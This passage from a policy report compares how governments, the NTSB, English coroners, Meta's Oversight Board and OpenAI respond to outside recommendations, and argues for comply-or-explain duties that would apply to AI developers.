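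Anna Stuers, the secretary of the dialogue, says the committees explained their refusals in a "transparent, detailed and comprehensible" way and that participants felt politicians took them seriously. She helps run the process, so her account needs support from someone with less at stake, but the final reports are public, so anyone can check her description of the committees' reasons.

### The French president's promise

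In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced a climate convention of 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to propose ways of cutting French emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. He promised that, "sans filtre" (unfiltered), he would put the most fully developed proposals to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or enact them directly by regulation (Pech and Pisani-Ferry 2020, *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*). The convention produced 149 proposals in June 2020.

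Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale of the state "making a promise it cannot keep". The promise did not define "most fully developed", and a president cannot stop parliament from amending a bill.

Counts of how many proposals France adopted vary by source and date. Macron committed to following up 146 of the 149 (98%). In December 2020, Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, insisted that the government take up every proposal unfiltered, in an article republished as CDURABLE.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020). Researchers who had observed the convention wrote in *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021) that by March 2021 it was increasingly questionable whether the measures would pass unfiltered.

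*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which covers the longest period, found that France had implemented 20% of the convention's recommendations and another 51% in a modified form. A minister could therefore truthfully say that France had acted on 71% of them, even though it had carried out only one in five as written.

The convention's members judged the result much more harshly. At their final session, they voted on whether the government's decisions would bring France closer to its emissions target, and the average mark was barely 2.5 out of 10, Natura Sciences reported. This low mark is compatible with a high adoption rate, because a government can adopt most of an assembly's proposals and still leave out the ones that would have cut emissions most.

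The French government did publish a comment on each measure in an online tracker, which Réseau Action Climat quotes. In response to a proposal to encourage shared or cleaner commuting, the government commented that it was putting forward an amendment to the 2021 budget bill. Readers can learn from such a comment what the government is doing, but they have to work out for themselves how much of the proposal it has left out.

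Others could ask why the government had left proposals out, but it did not have to answer them promptly. In May 2021 a member of parliament, Paula Forteza, submitted a citizen's written question to the environment minister about the promise to take up the proposals unfiltered. *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (Forteza, 2021) shows that she renewed the question in January 2022 and that it lapsed that June, when her term ended.

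When a government promises to adopt an assembly's proposals, any change it makes, even a sensible one, looks like a betrayal. A Belgian committee can refuse a recommendation without breaking its word, as long as it gives reasons. On the published figures, France acted in some form on a larger share of its convention's proposals than the Belgian parliament did on the care assembly's, although the two counts may use different definitions. Yet the French citizens were bitterly disappointed, while the Belgians reportedly felt respected. The expectations each government had created probably explain part of the difference.

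Neither case is typical. Dunlop, Kozarev and colleagues (2025) surveyed public administrations for the European Commission about their experience of citizen participation. The administrations said political commitment and publicity most influenced whether an exercise had any effect, and they often mentioned citizens' frustration at slow follow-up. A procedure like the Belgian one can keep a recommendation on the agenda after political enthusiasm fades, but parliament can still reject it.

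### What happened to 571 proposals in Spain

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) examines a varied sample of 39 processes that Spanish local authorities ran in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011, while other studies of citizen participation tend to concentrate on famous examples. Most of the 39 differed from citizens' assemblies. They included strategic plans, advisory councils and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend a set sum.

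The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each process and traced their outcomes as of 2014, using official records and 162 interviews. They dropped proposals on which their sources seriously contradicted each other, which left 571. Local authorities had fully implemented 36%, partly implemented or modified about 32%, and rejected or abandoned about 32%. Proposals that a council accepted but did nothing about counted as rejected.

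Next they estimated how each characteristic of a proposal affected its chances, holding the others constant. The table lists every characteristic that had a statistically significant effect.

| Type of proposal | Chance of full implementation | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| Outside funding available | 49% | 21% |
| No outside funding | 31% | 36% |
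| In line with existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| Challenges existing policy | 26% | 40% |
| Strong support from both politicians and officials | 46% | 20% |
| Support from only one group, or neither | 17% | 50% |
| From a process with facilitators, outside consultants and high-quality information | 45% | 23% |
| From a process with none of these | 24% | 44% |
| From a participatory budget | 51% | 19% |
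| From another kind of process | 30% | 36% |

The size and wealth of the municipality made no significant difference. Authorities were cherry-picking proposals that were cheap or that they already liked. Font and colleagues think many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without any public participation.

The figure for internal support may exaggerate its effect. Interviewers asked about support years later, once the outcomes were known, and an official who had dropped a proposal might not remember favouring it. The overall implementation rate may also be too high, because officials supplied much of the information and the worst-run processes had often left too few records to be included in the sample.

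Some councils made proposals hard to trace. *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes* (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, 2016) describes processes that ended without a list of proposals and others that produced several competing lists. Where a council merged these lists into one document, it could drop a proposal without having to reject it, and participants often had no way to hold anyone responsible for the omission.

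According to the same article, councils usually gave the public no reason when they dropped or substantially changed a proposal. By comparison, British companies in the study by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues left only about a sixth of their departures unexplained. A listing rule required the companies to explain, while the Spanish councils were under little outside pressure even to organise participation.

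Participatory budgets did better, perhaps because the council had already set the money aside. Residents also often helped oversee the work afterwards. Font and colleagues suggest that officials are less likely to cherry-pick when someone is watching, but they could not separate the effect of the oversight from that of the money.

### How governments answered comments on AI

Governments have also asked the public about AI without promising to answer each suggestion. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three consultations from 2023 and 2024. The United States received 326 comments on AI models whose internal parameters anyone can download, Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 responses to a draft plan for adopting AI ethically.

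Colombia gave people just over a week to comment and published the final plan six days later. The ministry said its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used them to improve the plan. But Aaronson and Moreno found that the final plan had the same structure and content as the draft and did not mark what had changed. The American agency's final report mentioned the consultation without showing how any comment had affected its conclusions.

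Australia did considerably more. Five months after its consultation closed, the government published an interim response that summarised what people had said and linked their concerns to specific measures. One measure was a temporary expert group that advised on safeguards until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno judged none of the three governments responsive, because none had really changed its policy in response to the comments. This seems harsh on Australia, whose response they describe as connecting submissions to actions. They tested whether a government adopted what people wanted. A duty to respond requires only a decision and reasons, and Australia came much closer to meeting that standard than the other two.

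Such a duty would be difficult to apply to these consultations because hundreds of people and companies chose to take part and each made their own points, some of which conflicted. In the American case, they were answering nine questions with 52 sub-questions. A government can summarise such material selectively without anyone noticing. An assembly turns its members' views into a short agreed list, which leaves the government less room to choose which views to acknowledge.

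### Accident investigators in the United States

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It cannot make rules itself. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board sends each recommendation to the organisation best able to act on it, which may be a federal agency, manufacturer, operator or trade union.

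The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* requires the transport secretary to send the Board a formal written reply to each recommendation within 90 days. The department's current order, DOT (2026), shortens this to 30 days for recommendations the Board classes as urgent.

The secretary can adopt a recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*, the secretary must propose a timetable for whatever is adopted and give reasons for whatever is refused. Suppose the Board recommends a new cockpit alarm in all airliners, and the secretary agrees to require it only in newly built ones. The reply must say when the rule for new aircraft will come and why older ones are exempt. The American secretary therefore has to justify dropping part of a proposal,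 whereas the dropped part could go unmentioned in the French tracker.

The Board keeps a public database of all its recommendations, described in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*. It classes replies as acceptable or unacceptable and can keep a recommendation open for years. Congress has told the Board to notify two congressional committees if certain reports on its recommendations are more than 30 days late, according to a note to the law reproduced by Counsel Stack.

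Agencies may reply promptly to a recommendation but take years to act on it, if they act at all. The news programme InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reported that agencies eventually adopt most of the Board's recommendations but never adopt many others. Hundreds remain open for years while agencies debate whether the safety benefits justify the costs. After an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, Board member Todd Inman said several hundred aviation recommendations were still open.

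A high adoption rate could have causes other than the duty to reply. The Board's recommendations come with a detailed account of how people died, and the department would face severe criticism if it refused to adopt one and a similar accident followed. An evaluator who finds a fault in an AI model before it has hurt anyone may have equally good evidence but would put much less pressure on the developer.

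### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths. If they find circumstances that could cause more deaths, the law requires them to send a report to whoever may have the power to act. Recipients have 56 days to reply in writing, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. They must say what they have done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why they propose no action. Coroners issued 713 such reports in 2024, according to Hill Dickinson's *Overview of Chief Coroner's annual report 2024*.

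Recipients can be private organisations as well as public bodies, so English law already obliges companies to answer an outsider's safety concerns. In the American system, the 90-day duty applies to the transport secretary but not to a manufacturer that receives a recommendation from the Board.

Many recipients of coroners' reports have ignored the deadline. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project at King's College London, found that 1,495 reports (28%) had received no response and another 741 (14%) only a partial one. The charity Patient Safety Learning, which also reports these figures, adds that coroners cannot ask further questions or request updates on promised reforms. At the time of the analysis, no official body monitored whether recipients replied or did what they had promised.

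The Chief Coroner has since begun to name bodies that do not reply. The law firm TLT reports that she announced the policy in September 2024 and it took effect in January 2025. The list is published every six months, after coroners' offices have confirmed that no reply arrived. The June 2026 list, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), includes NHS England, which runs the health service. NHS England missed the deadline despite the threat of being named, so that threat alone does not always produce a reply.

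The list also covers only recipients that don't respond. The larger gap is that a hospital can promise new training, never provide it, and not appear on the list. TLT thinks the system relies too heavily on goodwill and reputation and risks becoming a formality.

### What the stronger duties have in common

The four systems in the table all produced public replies, but they differ in how easily an organisation could avoid a recommendation.

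| | Belgian dialogue | French convention | NTSB | Coroners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of recommendation | Separate items | 149 separate items | Separate items | Concerns in a report on one or more deaths |
| Who must reply | Parliamentary committee and minister | Nobody by law; the president gave a promise | Transport secretary | Recipient named by the coroner |
| Time limit | Progress meeting within a year of discussing the reply | None in the promise | 90 days, or 30 if urgent | 56 days |
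| Public record | Committee's final report | Government's tracker | Board's database | Judiciary's website |
| Who checks delivery | Citizens' Council | No permanent body | The Board | Nobody; the Chief Coroner lists missing replies |

Separate, numbered recommendations prevent an organisation from answering ten requests with one general statement. They also give everyone the same list to check, which some of the Spanish processes lacked. But numbered recommendations can still be unclear. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government responded better to detailed proposals, perhaps because officials could see what to do, or perhaps because it is harder to claim credit for a detailed proposal without carrying it out.

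A deadline makes a failure to reply a visible breach, because the organisation can no longer say indefinitely that it is still considering its position. But a deadline and a named recipient are not enough to ensure a reply. The law set both for coroners' reports, and nearly three in ten still went unanswered.

The checking body seems to make a large difference, though the evidence is indirect. The Belgian council and the NTSB still exist when the reply arrives, know what they asked for and can raise it again, whereas a coroner has to move on to other deaths. The recipients also differ, since the transport secretary hears from the NTSB constantly and has a department to write the replies, while a small care home may receive one coroner's report in its history. A large AI developer would be more like the transport secretary. It would receive recommendations regularly and could afford to answer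 them, so it would have little excuse for not replying.

Better evidence would require comparing similar bodies with and without someone checking on them. Research on citizens' assemblies in particular is thin. *The impact of deliberative mini-publics*, from the London School of Economics, reviewed 121 articles on assemblies about climate and energy and identified their effect on accountability as one of the gaps.

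### Choosing the easy recommendations

Critics can object that a duty to respond encourages cherry-picking, because an organisation that may refuse any recommendation will accept the easy ones, refuse the rest and advertise how many it has accepted. Suppose an assembly gives an AI developer ten recommendations. Eight describe things the developer already does, one would delay its next model by three months, and one would give outside evaluators permanent access. The developer accepts the eight and announces that it has followed 80% of the public's advice.

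Organisations do cherry-pick proposals. In Spain, cheap and familiar proposals were the most likely to be adopted, and in France the government preferred incentives to regulation. But the Spanish councils mostly gave no reasons, so cherry-picking happens even without a duty to respond. Such a duty at least makes the choice public. The developer in the example would have to publish its reasons for refusing the delay and the access, the two decisions that outsiders most need to understand.

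Font and colleagues note that an authority may have sound reasons for rejecting or altering a proposal, and that public explanations then become crucial. For example, an assembly may overlook a cost or ask for something unlawful. People need to see the authority's reasons to judge whether a refusal is justified or merely convenient.

Partial acceptance is a bigger loophole than refusal. It was the most common outcome in France and covered almost a third of the Spanish proposals. Font and colleagues' partial category included schemes that councils had started and then abandoned, and facilities built in a different part of town. The American rule deals with this best, because a secretary who adopts part of a recommendation must give reasons for refusing the rest.

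A monitoring body could also list separately the actions an organisation was already taking and the changes it made in response to recommendations, as some observers of the Belgian dialogue have done. In the example, the developer's score would fall from eight out of ten to none out of two. The assembly could say in advance which recommendations it considers most important, so that the developer could not hide a refusal of the assembly's first priority among minor acceptances.

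A duty to respond could still influence what an assembly asks for. Members who want a high success rate may propose things they expect the organisation to accept, and then even a perfect record of acceptance would mean little. The Belgian rules offer some protection because citizens choose the topic, the wording of the question and the experts. An AI developer that controlled those choices could prevent the assembly from making difficult recommendations.

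## Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has committed itself to responding to its Oversight Board, though no law required it to. The board's 21 members come from around the world and include academics and former journalists. They review how the company moderates posts. Meta also develops AI and has held public forums about it, but its longest record of answering outsiders is with the board, which began issuing decisions in January 2021.

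### Binding rulings and optional recommendations

Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals can ask the board to decide whether a post should stay up. Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so could break the law, according to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The board can overrule Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported when the company published the board's charter.

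The Oversight Board's rulings reach very few users. In 2024 people submitted about 558,000 appeals and the board issued 65 decisions. To change the rules for everyone else, the board makes recommendations, which are effectively comply-or-explain. Meta can refuse them, but it has promised to answer each one publicly within 60 days. Meta said in *Facebook’s First Quarterly Update on the Oversight Board* (2021) that it explains its reasons where it disagrees with all or part of a recommendation.

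Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table of its answers, uses five categories:

- implementing fully
- implementing in part, which means that Meta agrees with the overall aim and will do some related work
- assessing feasibility
- work Meta already does
- no further action, which is a refusal

The board says Meta has kept its promise to respond, whereas more than a quarter of coroners' reports in England and Wales received no reply. But Meta can meet the deadline by answering that it is assessing feasibility, without making a decision.

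### How many recommendations Meta has followed

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* counts 317 recommendations since January 2021. It says Meta has implemented, is making progress on or reports already following 74% of them. The board's breakdown, as of 18 August 2025, is less favorable to Meta.

| The board's assessment | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
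| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after assessing feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Published evidence supports only the first two rows, about a third of the total. The first four rows add up to 77%, slightly more than the headline figure, and the board does not explain the difference. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a December 2025 review of its first five years, goes further and says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. That can be true only if work in progress and unproven claims count as implementation.

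Meta had answered 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Its table lists another 24 answers between January and 7 August 2026, which would bring the total to about 350. Of those 24, Meta accepted four in full and 11 in part, and said it already did what another four asked. It was still assessing three and had refused two. The board made nine more recommendations in September 2026, when it ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

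### When a recommendation counts as complete

The Oversight Board and Meta measure implementation differently. Under the method in the board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, Meta gets full credit only if published information shows that it did what the board asked, so many recommendations specify what evidence would show this. Meta marks a recommendation "complete" once it has done what it promised in its response to the board, even if it promised only part of what the board wanted.

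For example, the board asked Meta to ensure that its new research tool, the Content Library, was at least as useful as CrowdTangle, the tool it replaced. The test was whether at least 75% of a representative sample of users said in a survey that they could reasonably carry on with their research. Meta marked the recommendation complete in its report on the second half of 2025, citing user feedback and a public log of improvements but no survey result.

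In 2023, the board asked Meta for the data it uses to check how accurately it enforces its rules on violent threats. Meta also lists this request as complete, but the board wrote in December 2025 that Meta had not provided the data.

In a third case, after the 2022 Brazilian election, the board asked Meta for a framework for judging its efforts to protect elections, with published measures of success and reports on individual countries. Meta lists this as fully implemented, but in October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) said that the company still had no public metrics showing how effective its enforcement was.

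The board also grades Meta's answers, but not the reasons Meta gives. An answer is "comprehensive" if it addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a concrete timeline and commits to action. A company that refuses outright can meet only the first criterion, so the board would class even a well-argued refusal as "not comprehensive". By contrast, the board gave the top grade to Meta's answer on publishing its list of dangerous organisations, although Meta declined to publish the list after assessing feasibility. A body that monitored AI developers would need a separate grade for refusals, perhaps based on the FRC's criteria for a good explanation.

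### Cross-check: an acceptance and a refusal

Meta normally removes a post soon after finding that it breaks the rules. Under a programme called cross-check, it leaves up posts by certain prominent users while staff review them again, to avoid wrongly removing posts that matter. A whistleblower revealed the programme in 2021, and Meta then asked the board for advice.

In December 2022, the Oversight Board reported in *Meta’s cross-check program* that Meta took more than five days on average to decide on posts from listed users, and had chosen many of those users for business reasons. The board made 32 recommendations. In its answers, dated 3 March 2023, Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, refused five and said it would assess one.

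Meta accepted in full a recommendation to stop running cross-check with a backlog. It said the volume of posts and sudden news events caused delays, and it committed to eliminating the backlog for listed users but gave no deadline. It later told the board that resolution times for 90% of review tasks had fallen by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. If the average decision time of five days fell by the same proportion, it would be about five hours.

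This looks like a real change in conduct, and it addressed the harm that worried the board most. But the 96% figure comes from Meta and leaves out a tenth of the tasks, which may include the slowest. Meta had also said that when volumes surged, it might let earlier decisions stand automatically after a certain time. That would shorten the queue without faster review, and the figure does not separate the effect of automatic decisions from that of faster review.

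The board also asked Meta to publicly mark the accounts of some protected users, including politicians, media organisations and business partners, and to let other protected users choose whether to be marked. Meta refused, arguing that a mark would attract attackers, who would file false reports and lengthen the backlog, and that some protected users might exploit their status to post harmful material.

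Meta's explanation is better than boilerplate because it describes how the proposal could damage this particular programme. But it is not specific, because it includes nothing an outsider could check, such as how often attackers target protected accounts or what happened in a trial. It also treats everyone on the lists alike. A president is an obvious target whether or not the account is marked, and Meta did not say why it could not mark at least the accounts of heads of government or its own business partners.

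Meta gave even less of a reason for refusing to publish how many people saw rule-breaking posts while cross-check delayed their removal. It said only that it had no plans to share that type of data and might publish other figures in an annual report.

Some partial acceptances were close to refusals. The board wanted more than one employee to approve each addition to the lists. Meta replied that this would take too much staff time and offered audits and quality checks instead, but recorded the answer as "implementing in part". Another answer has weakened since 2023, when Meta agreed in part to separate users it protects for human rights reasons from those it protects for business reasons. By August 2026 its table listed that recommendation as "assessing feasibility".

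Meta also refused to let users apply for protection, because it feared that bad actors would exploit the process, but it offered to explore nominations from civil society groups. In October 2026, after Meta wrongly removed an Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings, the board said it was unclear why the movement's accounts were not in cross-check. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals the board criticised. Nobody outside Meta can check which other groups are missing from the lists.

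### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta made some of its biggest policy changes in years without involving the board. It ended its American fact-checking programme, dropped some limits on insults against gay people and women, and stopped scanning for less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship. Meta gave no examples or error rates to support this, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

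The duty to respond did not help, because it applies only after the board has made a recommendation. Meta could rewrite its rules without explaining the change until the board asked, whereas a British company that departs from the governance code has to explain itself even if no shareholder has asked.

In April 2025 the board said Meta had acted "hastily" in replacing fact-checkers with notes written by users, Dawn reported. The board made 17 recommendations related to the overhaul, and Meta answered them on 20 June. By August 2026, according to Meta's table, the company had accepted three in full and two in part, and had refused two. It was still assessing the feasibility of the other ten, which included requests to examine how the new rules affected immigrants and LGBT people, and to compare the users' notes with professional fact-checking.

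Late in 2025 Meta did ask for the board's advice on extending the notes to other countries, including what principles should guide it and where the scheme might be unsuitable, according to Digital Journal. But it did not consult the board about whether to abandon the old system. In German-speaking Belgium, by contrast, citizens choose the topics for their assemblies, which makes it harder for politicians to keep difficult decisions from them.

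### Recommendations about design and revenue

Most of the board's recommendations concern the wording of rules, notices to users or how moderators work. Meta can often adopt these without changing what it sells. The board's advice on COVID-19 misinformation included a more intrusive request for an independent review of whether Meta's news feed and recommendation algorithms amplified harmful health misinformation. Meta would have had to publish its own earlier research on the question. It refused the request in June 2023.

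In May 2026 Meta also refused to create separate rules for AI-generated content, but it partly agreed to attach information about a file's origin to content from its own AI tools, which does affect its products. When the board asked it to keep business considerations out of decisions on posts that matter for human rights, Meta accepted in part but said such considerations would always be inherent in its operations.

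These few cases show that a company can accept a high share of recommendations and still refuse changes to its main product's design. Recommendations to an AI developer would often concern the design of its main product, for example whether to release a model or which abilities to leave out. The cases do not prove that Meta refuses whatever might cost it money, since nobody has published the cost of each recommendation.

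### Whether the board has made a difference

The best evidence for the board's influence concerns "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta treated the word as praise when people used it of anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, and as a result had removed more content because of "shaheed" than because of any other single word. The board recommended a narrower rule and supplied the reasoning for it, and Meta adopted the rule. The board's own data team found that the daily number of posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views was 19.5% higher after the change. News events could explain part of the rise, because the team compared different months and had no control group.

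Meta also began labelling AI-generated and altered content in May 2024, after the board had argued that labels restrict speech less than removal. The trade site Social Media Today called the board successful and credited it with significant shifts in policy, though its article relied heavily on the board's own five-year review. By contrast, Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* described Meta as willing to change the program but reluctant to make key details public.

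Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group in Brussels, told reporters that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the board began. He thought effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms work. The board decided about one case for every 8,600 appeals in 2024, which supports his point about size. Whether moderation has got worse depends partly on how one weighs harmful posts against wrongful removals, both of which the board was set up to consider.

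The board admits to "frustrations" and says it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. It replies to critics that no other outside body can question Meta's leaders and obtain answers to its recommendations. It also argues that a refused recommendation can still do some good by revealing information that campaigners and others can use. Cross-check supports this argument, because Meta's answers gave the public more information about how the programme worked even where Meta refused to change it.

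### Dependence on Meta's data and money

The board's access to information depends on Meta's cooperation. It learned about the problems with cross-check only after a whistleblower went to the press, and it later accused the company of not being "fully forthcoming" about the programme. Meta's *tracking impact* page says that the company bases its assessments of the board's impact mainly on internal data. The board can demand proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented, but it cannot collect that proof from Meta's systems itself. Outside evaluators of AI models would face the same difficulty if a developer decided which models and records they saw.

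Meta also pays for the board, through a trust meant to keep the board independent of the company. The trust is irrevocable, so if Meta dislikes a decision, it cannot take back money it has already committed. Members serve fixed terms. Under the charter, Meta chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other founding members jointly with them. A committee of the board now selects candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them.

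These safeguards protect individual rulings fairly well. The board has repeatedly criticised Meta in public, including over the 2025 policy changes, and no member has to fear that a harsh decision will lose the board the money already in the trust. The safeguards do less to protect the board's future. Meta added $30 million in 2024, enough to fund operations through 2027, while the board made targeted budget cuts. The board will need more money to operate in 2028, and Meta is its only established funder. The board has urged other technology companies to accept independent oversight, but by December 2025 no other social media platform had set up or joined such a body.

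An AI developer could reduce this dependence by committing money for longer or by paying into a fund shared with its competitors. A compulsory levy would go further, because no single company could decide whether its overseer kept operating.

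## Public consultations run by AI developers

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all asked ordinary people how AI models should behave. OpenAI's 2025 study is the most useful of these for judging comply-or-explain, because the company published reasons for rejecting some of what people wanted.

### People's rankings and OpenAI's rules

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour, called the Model Spec, which cover topics such as when a model should refuse a request and how it should handle political disputes. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people that compared their preferences with these rules.

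The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts (messages a user might send to a chatbot) on subjects where people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their choices, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

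OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its own models, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a model that ranked answers at random would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules. The model may therefore have favoured answers that people tend to like even where the Model Spec says little. Staff who know what the rules are meant to say could not check this at scale because the method needed hundreds of thousands of rankings.

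### From disagreements to proposals

OpenAI used two methods to turn the largest disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted new wording. The ranking model then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and OpenAI selected drafts that brought these rankings closer to the participants'.

In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. A model then classified each draft as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But this method becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

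OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants could not have seen in a single answer, such as mass manipulation. Rules with more authority in the Model Spec were harder to change.

OpenAI collected the public's views, wrote the proposals and decided which to adopt. A citizens' assembly produces a list of recommendations that anyone can compare with the reply, but OpenAI's participants produced no such list. Outsiders can search the survey data, which OpenAI published, for preferences that the company never turned into a proposal, though this takes far more work than reading a list.

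### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's account of the study, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same three. The table's last column grades OpenAI's reasons as specific or general.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
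| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | Clarifies the existing rule | Not needed |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale targeting of individuals | General |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work | Mostly general |

The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", which a reader could have taken to exclude a speech for a named candidate. The new wording allows such a speech as long as it does not manipulate a particular person or group.

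OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content is plausible, since a campaign could use a chatbot to write a different message for each voter based on that voter's fears. But any AI developer could give the same reason. OpenAI could have made it specific by citing attempts to misuse its models, or tests of how persuasive their tailored messages were.

OpenAI's reason for deferring the proposal on erotica is slightly more informative. It said the proposal matched a position it had already intended to take, and readers can check this against earlier versions of the Model Spec. It did not say what the further research had to show or when it would decide. Under the FRC's criteria for a good explanation, OpenAI gave a rationale but was weak on timing.

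OpenAI accepted a clarification of an existing rule but did not adopt two larger changes, much as the Spanish councils preferred proposals that fitted existing policy. But three proposals are too few to establish a pattern, and neither refusal was obviously self-serving, since in both cases OpenAI withheld something that many users wanted. OpenAI wrote only that these two areas "stood out" among the changes it had not adopted, so it may have rejected others without giving a reason.

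### A survey without deliberation

The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* distinguishes these assemblies from opinion polls by their phases for learning, deliberation and decision-making. OpenAI's participants gave their preferences without a learning or deliberation phase. The company acknowledges that they judged answers in isolation. They could support erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally reliant on a chatbot.

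OpenAI weighed the survey results against risks that the participants had no chance to discuss. Some supporters might have changed their minds after hearing about those risks, which is a good reason to treat the result cautiously, but OpenAI had designed the survey itself. An assembly could have questioned child-safety specialists and OpenAI's engineers before voting. If its members had still supported the change, OpenAI would have needed a better reason to refuse it.

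The participants also never saw the final proposals. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations and says its interpretation may not match what they meant. In an earlier trial, 500 Americans did see the result. OpenAI funded that trial, according to Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT*. The participants considered three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion, and helped build a "moral graph" of the values they judged wisest. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reports that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if the vote had not favoured their own value. However, they were judging a set of values rather than a change to a company's rules.

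Universities also write up what participants say. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) contains 16 recommendations from its event with 99 participants, and states that the university wrote them and that they are not a verbatim record. But the university addressed them to governments, so it had less reason than OpenAI to leave out inconvenient demands.

### What OpenAI has done since

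In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released a dataset of what the same participants thought a good answer should contain. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria. One version of the dataset keeps conflicting views. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it includes requests both to avoid religious commentary and to include the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

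An average of about 17 people contributed to the criteria for each prompt. That is a small group for inferring what people worldwide want on a contested subject, although OpenAI can look for patterns across many prompts.

The researchers then tested whether the criteria predicted people's preferences. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. The criteria are therefore somewhat informative about the group's preferences but a poor guide to any one person's.

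This follow-up also showed that OpenAI could reach most of its original participants again. It asked them to rank more answers, and could also have asked whether the 2025 proposals reflected their views. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI. The dataset lets outsiders see where a model departs from people's wishes, but it does not oblige OpenAI to explain why.

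OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec and that staff from across its departments approve the final version. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes and that it is investing in collective alignment, its name for this kind of consultation. Public feedback is one of several inputs, alongside internal testing, policy changes and new products. Because the Model Spec is public, outsiders can at least see when a rule changes and ask why.

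### Anthropic's constitution and Meta's forums

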